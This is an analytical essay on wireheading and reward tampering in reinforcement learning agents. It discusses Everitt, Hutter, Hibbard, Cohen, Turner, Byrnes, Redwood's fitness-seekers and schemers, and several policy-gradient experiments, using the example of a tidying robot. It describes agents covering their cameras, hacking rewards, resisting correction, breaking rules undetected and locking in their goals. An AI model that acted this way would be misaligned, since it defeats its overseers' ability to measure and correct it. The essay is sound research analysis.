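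Suppose the robot considers rewriting its reward program to always return 1. It predicts that it would then stop tidying and that ten toys would soon lie on the floor. An ordinary planner counts the rewards it would receive after the change, and at γ = 0.9 expects a return of 10. The new planner scores the same future with its current reward function, under which ten toys give 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0 per step. Rewriting the program is therefore worth about 0 and tidying is worth 6, so the robot has no reason to tamper with its program, even if it understands how.

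This design assumes the agent has a reward function it can apply to imagined futures. Everitt and colleagues also assume the agent learns and acts in the same environment where the reward program runs. They expect many of their results to carry over to agents that learn from stored data, but leave the details for later work.

The principle doesn't prevent an agent from tampering with the function's inputs. If the robot's current function scores camera pictures, a picture taken from behind a cloth still gets 1. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own design principles, and say that combining principles can remove both incentives.

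Scoring by the present function can also give an agent a reason to resist correction. If the owner decides that toys may stay out on Sundays, toys left out still lower the robot's score under its present function. A robot that foresaw the change could therefore prefer to block the update, and Everitt and colleagues count such blocking as a form of reward tampering. In their related example, an agent that is supposed to learn whether to collect rocks or diamonds finds that it can get more reward by changing its reward function and avoiding correction.

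One remedy is to make the agent learn its reward function in a way that its actions can't influence. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* describes such learning as similar to updating beliefs about a fact, and impossible to manipulate. Agents can often influence ordinary feedback. In one example from the paper, an algorithm is rewarded indirectly when a user enters the right password, so it has a reason to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it. The tidying robot's owner would need to give feedback that the robot's actions couldn't influence, which is difficult because people make mistakes and an agent can deceive them.

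### Rewarding the state of the world

A covered camera is attractive only to an agent that values what its camera shows. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) proposes that the agent should instead value states of the world as its model represents them. Such a robot would predict that ten toys would still be on the floor after a cloth covered its camera, and would give that outcome a low score. Hibbard says he avoids methamphetamine for a similar reason. He predicts from his model of the world that as an addict he would no longer value his health or his wife, and he cares about both now.

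The design assumes that the model is accurate. Hibbard thinks this is a fair requirement, because an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The robot that mistakes a polished step for carpet has the same problem. A good model could therefore protect an agent of this kind from both wireheading and accidental self-destruction, as Turner's fourth premise would lead us to expect. However, the protection comes from what the agent values rather than from any limit on exploration.

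Someone also has to write the function that scores the modelled world. Everitt and Hutter point out that this is difficult if the goal is a vague one, such as making people happy, or if the model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can read. They also argue that agents that learn their goals from observation can still have an incentive to tamper, because such agents can arrange to see evidence for a goal that is easier to achieve.

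Everitt and Hutter's proposal, value reinforcement learning, treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which measures how good each state of the world really is. They proved that with this change alone, the agent still gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does, so it would wirehead too. They therefore restrict which actions it may take.

The restriction compares two probabilities for each state that an action could lead to: the probability B that the agent would receive a given reward there, and the probability C that the state deserves that reward, according to the agent's beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take the action only if B and C are equal for every reward.

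Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its owner wants a clear floor, and a 5 per cent chance that the owner wants a covered camera and toys everywhere. If it clears the floor, it expects a reward of 1 with 90 per cent probability, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the state deserves that reward. The two predictions agree, so the robot is allowed to tidy, and it can learn what its owner wants from the reward it receives. If it covers its camera, it is certain to receive a reward of 1 but thinks it only 5 per cent likely that the state deserves it. The robot is not allowed to cover its camera because these predictions differ.

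For the permissible actions, the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over the possible states s and utility functions u. The received reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The designer doesn't have to list the ways to wirehead, and doesn't have to read the agent's internal states to see whether it has interfered with its sensors.

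The theorem assumes that the agent takes one action and receives one reward, that at least one action is permissible, and that B and C agree whenever nobody has interfered with the reward. The argument that the agent learns the true utility function also assumes that the reward signal stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, which the curtain in the earlier example would violate. Everitt and Hutter showed how to remove the incentive but not how to build the whole agent, because they left open how to specify the beliefs about utility reliably.

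Cohen's proposals work by making his assumptions false. A short-sighted agent has little to gain from an experiment, although he warns that an agent that counts rewards only until a timer rings might stop the timer. He also suggests sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it, and making it care only about rewards that arrive before the door opens. If it could communicate only by text with that person, it should have no way to take over the outside world.

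Another of his designs is a pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst case it considers plausible. If it considers enough models of the world, at least one will predict a bad outcome for any plan that is very different from what the agent has done before. This design comes closest to what Turner's fourth premise describes, because the same caution stops the robot from trying unfamiliar stairs and from putting an unfamiliar cloth over its camera. However, the agent also avoids useful new plans, and the protection is weaker if the robot has already covered its camera by accident and seen its reward rise.

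### Whether training leads towards AIXI

Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but denies that trained agents come to resemble AIXI as they improve. AIXI is defined to choose actions by their predicted reward. Training instead changes a network in response to rewards it has already received, and the network may end up choosing actions in some other way. Turner wrote that he couldn't rule out agents that strongly value reward, but didn't consider them the default outcome.

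He concedes slightly too much to his opponents about AIXI. Even AIXI needs grounds for predicting that the cloth will bring reward, and a dogmatic prior or an early end to its exploration could leave it without any.

Cohen objects to Turner's view because he finds it hard to believe that an agent could become much better than any person at maximising reward without trying to. He accepts that a system trained for a narrow task may do well without reasoning about reward. But he argues that an agent that has to succeed in one unfamiliar video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it is supposed to achieve, and that it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen calls any such agent a reward maximiser, whatever else it might want. This step is open to doubt, because a person can use the score to learn a game and still not want to win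 by cheating.

Oliver Sourbut's reply to Turner relies less on what the agent wants. He expected agents that plan with a model and explore creatively to be a more promising route to general intelligence than model-free training. He thought such agents could leap to untried behaviour much more easily, perhaps including wireheading. He admitted that creative exploration was mostly a mystery to him, so his reply does not explain how an agent would make these leaps.

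This could matter even for agents far less powerful than AIXI. If engineers write a planner that ranks its plans by predicted reward, it might need to know only a little about cloth and lenses to cover its camera. Turner's denial is most convincing for networks that have no such ranking written into their code, such as those produced by the model-free methods to which he later limited his essay.

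## Untried actions and limited computation in trained policies

Model-free methods such as REINFORCE and PPO don't give an agent a planner that could predict the effect of putting a cloth over its camera. They update its policy only in response to actions it has taken, so whether the tidying robot learns to tamper depends on how often it tampers by chance. The convergence theorems assume unlimited training time, but real training runs sometimes end long before a very rare action has affected the policy.

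### The effect of a rare action

Suppose the robot makes one choice at a time, and each choice brings its reward at once. Action i has a score θᵢ and a reward rᵢ. The softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = e^θᵢ / Σⱼ e^θⱼ

and the average reward is J = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. If training raises θᵢ slightly, the probability of action i goes up by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times that amount, and the probability of every other action j goes down by pᵢpⱼ times that amount. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the slope of the average reward:

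∂J/∂θᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The difference rᵢ − J is the action's advantage, so the expected change in an action's score is its probability times its advantage.

The robot gets a reward of 1 for tidying and 10 for pressing its reward button. If it presses with probability p, its average reward is 1 + 9p, and pressing has an advantage of 9(1 − p). One unit of training, meaning one expected update at a learning rate of 1, raises the score for pressing by 9p(1 − p) and lowers the score for tidying by the same amount. The table compares two robots that differ only in their initial probability of pressing.

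| Starting probability of a press | Average number of presses in 100,000 trials | Chance of at least one press | Units of training until pressing is as common as tidying |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% | about 56,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | about 56 |

If a robot is a thousand times less likely to press the button, pressing takes about a thousand times as long to become common. The change also comes late and suddenly. After 99 per cent of the 56,000 units, the first robot still presses the button only about once in 10,000 choices, so someone watching it then would probably see only tidying.

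These figures use the expected update, which averages over everything the robot might do, but an actual run has to work from samples. Suppose the run groups trials in eights and compares each reward with its group's mean. If the robot tidies in all eight trials, every reward equals the mean and the policy doesn't change. If it presses the button in one of the eight, the mean is 2.125, and the update multiplies the odds of pressing by about seven. A robot that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing on each trial takes a million trials on average to press for the first time, but then needs only about 160,000 more before pressing is common. If the run stops after 100,000 trials, nine in ten such robots will never have pressed the button.

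This supports Turner's conclusion better than his argument about the convergence theorems, because it doesn't require the robot to die. It also applies to fatal actions. In a simulator that restarts after each fall, stepping off the ledge might earn a reward of 0 and tidying a reward of 1. If the robot steps off 10 per cent of the time at first, 1,000 units of training reduce this to about 1 in 2,000. If it starts at one in a million, the same training hardly changes the probability and teaches the robot almost nothing about ledges, so it stays off the ledge because it was unlikely to step off to begin with.

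Turner's fourth premise, that whatever keeps an agent from lethal actions also keeps it from wireheading, therefore holds when the two actions are equally rare at the start. But the update doesn't make them equally rare. A robot might begin with a one-in-a-million chance of rolling down the stairs and a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping a cloth on its camera. It could then learn to cover the camera long before it fell.

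### Plans with several unlikely steps

Tampering usually takes several steps. The robot may have to fetch a cloth, lift it above the lens and let go. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a 1 in a billion chance. In 100,000 attempts, the robot would then have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the sequence even once.

The calculation is much less reassuring if the later steps follow naturally from the first. A robot that also folds laundry might lift a cloth half the time once it is holding one, and drop it half the time after that. The sequence would then have a probability of 1 in 4,000 and would occur about 25 times in 100,000 attempts. Rewards for intermediate steps also make the sequence more likely. If picking up a cloth counts as tidying, training makes that step common for reasons unrelated to the camera.

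Long sequences can also slow down learning when the agent never lacks for samples. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an environment with at most three actions per state. They started the policy off with equal probabilities for all actions, let training begin in any state, and gave the method the exact slope at every update. They proved that it could still need at least

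(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to come within 0.07 of the best average value, on rewards between −1 and 1. Here η is the learning rate, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

The environment has a chain of key states, and the number of updates each one needs is at least roughly the number needed by the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, the state two places later would take at least about 32,000, and continuing two places at a time, the next would take 5.6 million and the one after that 13 billion. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be difficult, so the theorem doesn't mean that a household robot would learn this slowly. But evidently we can learn very little about the policy training finds in a year from a proof that it finds the best policy in the limit.

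Natural policy gradient methods avoid this slow growth by rescaling the update so that it depends on an action's advantage but not its probability. With exact gradients, the button robot that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing would take about 1.5 units of training, instead of 56,000, to press as often as it tidied. Li and colleagues note that this family of methods underlies PPO, one of the two algorithms that Turner named. However, a robot can't measure the advantage of pressing until it has pressed, so rescaling shortens the time from the first press to the habit without making the first press happen any sooner.

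### Reward as reinforcement

The sampled update has the form

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − average) × ∇ log π(a|s)

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the action just taken more likely. The reward only sets how far the weights move, and in which sense. It need not be among the network's inputs, and nothing in the formula tells the network to seek it.

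Turner built his account of reward on this observation. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he describes a person eating pizza with friends, whose brain produces reward in response to the taste. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to eating the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or the routine for taking out a wallet. It also strengthens thoughts about how rewarding the pizza will be, but only if the person had them. Turner therefore expects an agent to become a reward optimizer most easily if it already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

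Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot that gets reward for putting away trash. Rewarding its successes strengthens the computations it uses to recognise and grip trash. The robot might later learn, correctly, that pressing a certain button would produce reward and so strengthen its tendency to press. Turner sees no reason why it would want that, since nothing in its past has made it act for the sake of reward. Knowing what reward does, like knowing what a vacuum cleaner does, would not by itself give the robot a motive.

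Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim, saying instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction weakens his case slightly, because gradient descent changes whatever weights would have made the action more likely, including connections that played no part in the choice. If the robot happened to be predicting reward while it closed its gripper, the update could strengthen a link between the prediction and the gripper, making a prediction that hadn't influenced the choice part of the motive. Turner mentions this possibility for the pizza eater but considers it only one of many ways motives could develop.

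In a neural network, an update can also change the probability of an action that the agent didn't take, which complicates the arithmetic of rare actions. Turner's example is a person who already runs from wolves, is frightened by a bear, and ends up running from large furry animals in general. Similarly, a robot that has gained reward by throwing a blanket over toys could become more likely to throw one over its camera, or practice at keeping its view clear could make it less likely to. We can't predict which from the formula for separate scores, so its figures are a guide to how strongly learning depends on sampling, not a forecast for any particular network.

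Turner noted that he hadn't analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. Such agents may already have ideas about reward before their first reinforcement learning update, and reinforcement could strengthen those ideas.

### Stored habits and search at run time

Limited computation also restricts which plans a trained policy can find. A robot with ten possible actions per step has a million possible six-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. A trained policy evaluates almost none of them. It passes the camera image through its network once and acts on the result. This takes little computation, but it also means the policy won't find a new plan just because that plan would bring more reward.

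AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, simulates possible continuations of the game, using a trained network to suggest which moves to simulate and to judge the resulting positions. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion from 2024, counts this as optimising reward, because the program chooses moves by their predicted chance of winning. Turner disagrees. He expects an agent to optimise reward if its decisions come mostly from explicit search for reward, as in AIXI, but not if they come mostly from a network's judgement. He suggested in a later footnote that the key factor was probably the fraction of an agent's computation that comes from search at run time.

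This fraction matters because search can find plans that training never reinforced. A planner that scored all million six-step plans by the reward each would actually bring would find the one that covers its camera, however unlikely its trained policy was to produce that plan. If it could score only 1,000 plans, chosen at random, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that one. If the 1,000 were drawn from its trained policy instead, the chance could be far lower. And if a network trained on honest tidying scored the outcomes, it might give a covered lens a low value even when the search included that plan.

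Limited computation can thus prevent wireheading in an agent that would wirehead if it thought of it, but it doesn't give the agent comparable protection against death. A robot that examines too few futures to find the cloth may also fail to notice that its route to the next toy passes over the top of the stairs. The robot can go on tidying without finding the cloth, but a fall down the stairs can destroy it. It therefore needs some other protection, such as habits learned in a simulator.

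Another contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* argued that habit and search are also less distinct than Turner's restriction to model-free methods suggests. Suppose an agent has to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the levers then swap, the network keeps pulling left because it has learned a fixed action. Even with more training, it unlearns the habit slowly.

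Suppose a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, receives the same training, but with its past rewards as input and the levers swapping from time to time. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen, because it has learned to treat failures as evidence of a swap. If the good lever gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the bad one 30 per cent, each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 7/3. Five failures in a row multiply them by about 69, enough to overcome initial odds of 1 to 50.

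A model-free algorithm can therefore produce a network that learns from reward as it runs and picks the actions it expects to bring reward. This is a good objection to any claim that the training algorithm alone determines whether an agent optimises reward. However, it applies only if the network receives its rewards, or something that reveals them, as input, and if training includes enough changes to make adaptation useful. A robot trained only in one room on one unchanging task would gain nothing from such a mechanism. The lever-puller also uses rewards only as evidence about levers and does not look for a way to alter the rewards themselves.

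Planning can also turn back into habit. The same contributor points out that once the recurrent network has solved the problem, a simple rule that counts recent rewards could replace it and save millions of calculations per decision. Training under limits on computation favours such shortcuts in situations that recur, so the agent has fewer occasions to work out what reward is or where it comes from.

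### The selection argument and evolution

A more general reason many people expect reward optimizers is that training keeps whatever earns reward and discards the rest, so enough training should produce a policy that pursues reward.

Turner replied that this argument proves too much, and drew the same comparison with evolution as Cohen's interviewers did. He added that a training process that selects for reward selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours liking red objects as much as liking reward.

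The contributor who described the levers replied that evolution can't plan or model anything, yet it produced people who do both and who want to win when they play Go. So we can't infer that the products of a selection process lack these traits just because the process does. This is correct, but it answers a stronger claim than Turner's. He said only that the selection argument is too weak on its own to show that training yields reward optimizers. Evolution has produced creatures with many different aims, which is some evidence that selection doesn't determine what its products aim for.

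Turner's point about red objects is more useful, because it shows when training can select for one motive over another. While the robot's camera is uncovered, training can't select between a wish for reward and a wish for a clear floor. Once a cloth falls over the lens, leaving it there brings more reward than removing it, so training favours leaving it. Paul Christiano's objection that training tends to find the better of two policies applies fully here.

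The selection argument thus has a gap, which we can measure by calculating how likely training is to include a rare action such as tampering. Selection favours tampering over honest work only among the policies that training samples. If tampering never happens during training, we can't use the argument to predict whether the finished agent would tamper when it got the chance.

### The behavioral selection model

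The behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, is an attempt to specify more precisely which motives training favours. It applies to cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside an AI drives some part of its behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that the model uses a diagram of causes and effects. A pattern leads to actions, the actions affect the task and the reward, and the reward affects whether the pattern still influences the AI once the AI is in use. The model predicts that training will favour the patterns whose actions during training do most to preserve their own influence.

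Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of motives that do this about equally well:

- Fitness-seekers aim at keeping their influence, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some long-term goal, and want influence because it would help them achieve it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that happen to add up to the behaviour that training favours.

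For the tidying robot, a kludge might consist of a liking for toys in boxes, a habit of checking under the sofa and a tendency to throw blankets over anything it can't reach. If that combination earned as much reward as a single-minded pursuit of reward, training could not select between them. All three families would also exploit any flaw in the reward that they encountered in training, because training favours doing so.

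These motives would lead to different behavior in the owner's house, if that was the first place where the robot could reach its camera. A fitness-seeker that wanted reward would have a motive to cover the camera. The kludge would have no such motive and would probably keep picking up toys. A schemer would leave the camera alone if tampering might get the robot switched off, and so would a fitness-seeker that wanted to stay in use more than it wanted reward. So even under this model, only some of the motives that do well in training would naturally lead to wireheading.

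The motive that emerges depends on tendencies of training that are unrelated to reward, which Redwood Research calls implicit priors. A single goal such as reward applies in every task, so training may reinforce it more often than any one motive in a patchwork. Schemers share this advantage, but they need an extra line of reasoning to connect today's reward with their distant goal. That reasoning has no other use in training, so it might fade.

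I find the argument from simplicity less persuasive for narrow tasks. A robot that aims at reward still has to know how to find and grip a toy, so the aim is one more thing for the network to learn. It saves effort only if it helps the robot work out what to do in situations its habits don't cover, and a robot that clears the same floor every day faces few of them.

The model leaves out a lot, as its author concedes. The most important omission is an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which may turn out to be the main cause of its motives. The author compares AI systems with people, whose motives owe a great deal to culture as well as to natural selection, and expects the motives of AI systems to keep changing during use as they gain better memory and communicate more with one another. The model therefore works best as a description of what training alone would favour in an agent that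 thinks little about what it wants.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) puts part of this reasoning into equations. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward process and those that don't, and asks which kind dominates by the end of training. Three quantities decide the outcome:

- The skill gap is how much better the agent does when it reasons about reward than when it doesn't.
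- Learnability is how quickly each way of working improves with practice.
- Transfer is how far an improvement in one environment carries over to others.

On a single task, the two ways of working compete. Suppose the robot succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts when it seeks reward by thinking about what its grader will accept, and in 40 per cent when it simply tidies. Training then makes reward-seeking more common. But if 99 per cent of attempts are simple tidying, the robot gets far more practice at that, and may become perfect at it before reward-seeking has spread. The gap in success rates then closes, and training no longer favours either approach. Reward-seeking can still win if the gap is large and simple tidying improves slowly. It can also win if it starts with the lower success rate but improves fast enough to overtake simple tidying.

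Varied training can help reward-seeking compete with task-specific skills, because reasoning about a grader could be useful in every task, while skill at tidying up toys is useful in only a few. As a simplified example, suppose training on each task increases reward-seeking in every other task by a tenth as much as in the task itself, and the tasks are otherwise alike. Reward-seeking then grows 1 + (N − 1)/10 times as fast with N tasks as with one, which is ten times as fast with 91 tasks. Since growth is also proportional to the starting probability, 91 tasks would make up for a starting probability ten times lower, provided that skill at tidying didn't also spread between tasks.

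Similarly, in the full model, the lower the starting probability of reward-seeking, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. The author also ran simulations in which environments differed in their starting skills and in their similarity to one another. More variety still favoured reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage in skill on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

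Turner anticipated this idea in his 2022 essay. He wrote that if an agent were trained on a broad set of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them might reinforce reward-related thinking, while each task would reinforce its own skills only narrowly. He added that this training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. The equations give the conditions under which his concern would outweigh this counterargument.

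These results don't yet support a forecast, because the author describes several of the assumptions behind them as strong and unrealistic. These include the assumptions that an attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that gains from different tasks add up, and that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that also thinks about reward. The last seems plainly wrong for the robot, which needs the same grip whatever its reasons for tidying. The author thinks that relaxing it would make reward-seeking easier to reach. A commenter countered that reward-seeking may be a burdensome addition to skills the agent has to learn anyway, and that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking, so variety in tasks favours useful general skills of every kind.

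The author proposed testing the model on small language models, where researchers could set the skill gap and measure transfer directly, and thought it hopeless to check the assumptions one by one in existing training runs. Reward-seeking in this model means reasoning about the grader and acting on that reasoning. A robot that concluded its grader wanted a clear floor could therefore seek reward without ever touching its camera.

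### How the starting point can decide the motive

When two motives earn the same reward, the formula for a rare action implies that training will favour the one that is already more probable. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, explored this in July 2026 with a small model in which an agent chooses among three actions or ways of thinking. Motives with equal rewards have equal advantages, but the more probable one gets a larger update, which makes it more probable still and its next update larger again.

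Training can turn one motive's small lead over another into a large one. Suppose a robot at first fails in 90 per cent of its attempts, succeeds in 6 per cent because it wants a clear floor, and succeeds in 4 per cent because it wants reward. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, whatever the motive. If training follows the expected update until failures fall to 1 per cent, the robot will act from the wish for a clear floor in about 91.5 per cent of attempts and from the wish for reward in about 7.5 per cent. Swapping the two motives' starting shares would swap their final shares, but the robot's scores during training would be identical.

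*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved the general result for training that adjusts only the weights of a fixed set of policies, exactly and continuously. The share of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward shrinks to zero. Among the policies that earn the maximum, the ratio of a more common policy to a less common one always increases.

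A favourable start offers weaker protection when tampering earns more reward than honest work. In one of Geodesic's examples, an AI can do a task faithfully, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, or use a hack that always works. Suppose it starts by failing in 90 per cent of attempts, working faithfully in 9.9 per cent and hacking in 0.1 per cent. The score for faithful work then rises about 77 times as fast as the score for hacking, and faithful work makes up half of all attempts after about eight units of training. But once faithful work has taken over, hacking has an advantage of about 0.2. If the probability of hacking is still 1 in 1,000 by then, hacking will overtake faithful work after roughly 2,500 more units. If hacking has become rarer, this will take longer.

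An agent of this kind could therefore look trustworthy for most of its training and then change quickly. Whether it does depends on how long training lasts, so a designer who relies on a good starting point also has to know when to stop. The outcome also depends partly on chance, because actions are sampled. Geodesic found that with small groups and large steps, agents with the same starting point developed different habits depending on what they happened to try first. Some learned the hack even though the expected update from their starting point would have kept them faithful for the whole run.

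Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the mechanism on a language model, the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They first trained it to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions marked A and refuses those marked B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Apart from these marks, the questions are the same. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning on the A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name.

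The model adopted the Alice character almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B, even though it still had the knowledge it needed to answer. When trained on B instead, it adopted the Bob character. The pattern held across five random seeds, in models from other developers, and when the characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese.

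The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can select an existing policy along with behaviour that was neither rewarded nor penalised. A model could become willing to cover cameras in the same way, without a camera ever appearing in its training, if that willingness were part of a policy that did the training tasks well. However, the researchers had built both characters into the model in equal shares and distinguished them with obvious labels. Geodesic, which cites the experiment in support of its own model, calls for tests on traits that arise more naturally and says that its simulations don't prove that large language models learn this way.

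## Agents that foresee wireheading and decline to try it

An agent that understood how tampering would change it might refuse to tamper for that reason. Turner's fourth premise, that whatever keeps an agent from lethal actions will also keep it from wireheading, is strongest for such agents. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, made this case in a comment on Turner's essay. He wrote that an agent that explored perfectly would kill itself by dropping an anvil on its head, so engineers would presumably design one that explores only when it wants to and can look ahead before it decides. Perfect exploration would also mean trying cocaine many times and becoming addicted. The same foresight would let an agent avoid both outcomes.

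AIXI can't represent its own destruction, whereas Byrnes's agent has to understand the dangers of wireheading and self-destruction before it has experienced either. Byrnes also made a weaker claim than Turner did. He thought such an agent wouldn't *necessarily* try to maximise reward and might never wirehead.

### How an agent could come to protect its goal

In the tidying robot's first weeks, nothing covers its camera, so its reward goes up only when toys leave the floor. The robot may come to want a clear floor, reward, or both. Byrnes considers it hard to predict which, and his argument concerns the case where it mostly wants a clear floor. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand its own training and works out that covering its camera would bring a high reward, which would make it want to cover the camera again. It would then leave toys on the floor. Because the robot currently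 wants a clear floor, it doesn't cover the camera.

In a later essay, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. The essay describes an agent with one learning algorithm that improves its model of the world and another that changes its desires in response to reward. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only a person's model of the world, but trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a new desire. The robot could therefore learn all about covered cameras without starting to want one, and it would judge the plan by its current desires.

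From that point of view, death and addiction are about equally bad. Suppose the robot expects to put away ten toys a day for 1,000 days, or 10,000 in all. A fatal fall today would reduce the total to zero, and so would a lasting habit of sitting behind a cloth. If a single trial had a 30 per cent chance of starting the habit, trying it once would reduce the expected total by 3,000 toys and add none. A robot that cared only about toys would refuse the trial however small the risk. Current-RF optimization, in which a planner scores every future with its present reward function, also leads an agent to refuse, but engineers have to write that rule into the planner, whereas Byrnes's robot acquires its goal in training and protects it without such a rule.

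Byrnes thinks this applies to any agent with desires about the distant future. He imagines a man midway through a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. The man would refuse because he wants the campaign to succeed. Byrnes calls such goal preservation a very strong default but not inevitable. An agent may have other desires that lead it to accept a change in its goals, and people are often glad that their desires have changed with age.

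Byrnes doesn't offer any of this as a safety proposal. An agent that can protect its goals from corruption can also stop its programmers from correcting bad ones, and it might even alter its own learning rates. He would be happy for agents to avoid wireheading forever, but very unhappy if they locked in their values before their programmers had got those values right.

### An agent that wants both

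The argument needs the robot to value the task before it meets the temptation. We can calculate how much it needs to value it. Let w be the weight the robot puts on the state of the floor, and 1 − w the weight it puts on reward. Tidying scores 0.6 per step on both counts. Covering the camera brings a reward of 1, but the toys pile up until the floor scores 0. The robot therefore compares

tidy: 0.6w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6
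cover the camera: 0 × w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 − w

The robot keeps tidying only if w is above 0.4. A fall down the stairs scores 0 on both counts, so the robot avoids it at any value of w. Foresight alone keeps this robot off the stairs, but it keeps the robot away from the cloth only if the robot already cares enough about the floor. If the robot cared mostly about reward, it would use its foresight to find a cloth.

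Turner himself expects an AI to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary value. That would do no harm in this example if the weight on reward stayed below 0.6. But the threshold depends on how much reward tampering brings compared with honest tidying. If honest tidying brought 0.1 per step on both counts, the robot would need a w above 0.9 to decline to tamper.

### Small gaps between the task and the reward

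A critic in the same discussion replied to Byrnes that an agent with limited exploration would learn to value the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which the critic called an extremely strong condition. Rewards rarely measure the task exactly, even when an agent does what its designers intended.

This standard is too strict for what an agent might come to value. Another participant pointed out that an agent can learn to want something other than reward well before training is complete. A slightly inaccurate reward needn't prevent that. The critic's point is a stronger objection to the next step, in which the agent avoids every situation where task and reward diverge. Avoidance is feasible if reward tracks the task nearly everywhere and the only exception is a complete takeover of the reward signal. It is much harder if the agent can almost always score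 slightly better by departing from the task. For example, when people rate a language model's answers, the model can often score slightly higher by considering what will please the rater.

The tidying robot meets a gap of this kind whenever it nudges a toy under the sofa, where the camera can't see it. Suppose such a gap comes up in 500 of 1,000 tidying sessions, and the robot notices 95 per cent of them in time to avoid them, but goes through the other 25 or so. If w starts at 0.6 and each of these episodes moves 0.01 of weight from the floor to reward, w ends at about 0.35. The robot would then cover its camera, although it would have refused at the start.

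A well-known parable about goal preservation has a similar weakness. Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander changed the offer to a million dollars for a pill that makes Gandhi only 1 per cent more willing to kill. Gandhi might accept, but he would then be slightly less reluctant to take the next one. A foresighted Gandhi would commit to a limit in advance. The robot can set such limits only for gaps that it recognises.

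Byrnes accepts that the learning algorithm pulls an agent towards gaming its reward, and he compares this pull to a river's flow towards the sea. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes an AI in training that breaks rules without getting caught, at first in small and deniable ways. Each success brings reward, so the AI learns that undetected rule-breaking is generally good. Programmers could reduce the pull if they stopped updating the agent's desires at some point, but Byrnes thinks a single cut-off for everything would be too crude. An agent with fixed desires would also have to apply them to ideas it hadn't had when they formed.

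The robot assumes in its calculation that it will learn from small gaps to want reward in general. It might instead learn something much narrower, such as to like pushing toys under sofas, which wouldn't change its attitude to cloths.

### Raspberries and blueberries

Suppose training has made an agent like raspberries, and it learns of a maze with a blueberry that would bring a higher reward. Turner argued that a reflective agent would stay out of the maze. It would predict that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, which would mean fewer raspberries, so it would set its probability of exploring the maze to zero. He added that an agent might need only a crude understanding of its training to do this, since long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain, people had noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it. He wasn't sure how often real agents would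 reason this way.

Another participant found the combination bizarre, arguing that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, and that any sensible model-based agent would then go and get it. The participant bet that EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of experience, would take the blueberry.

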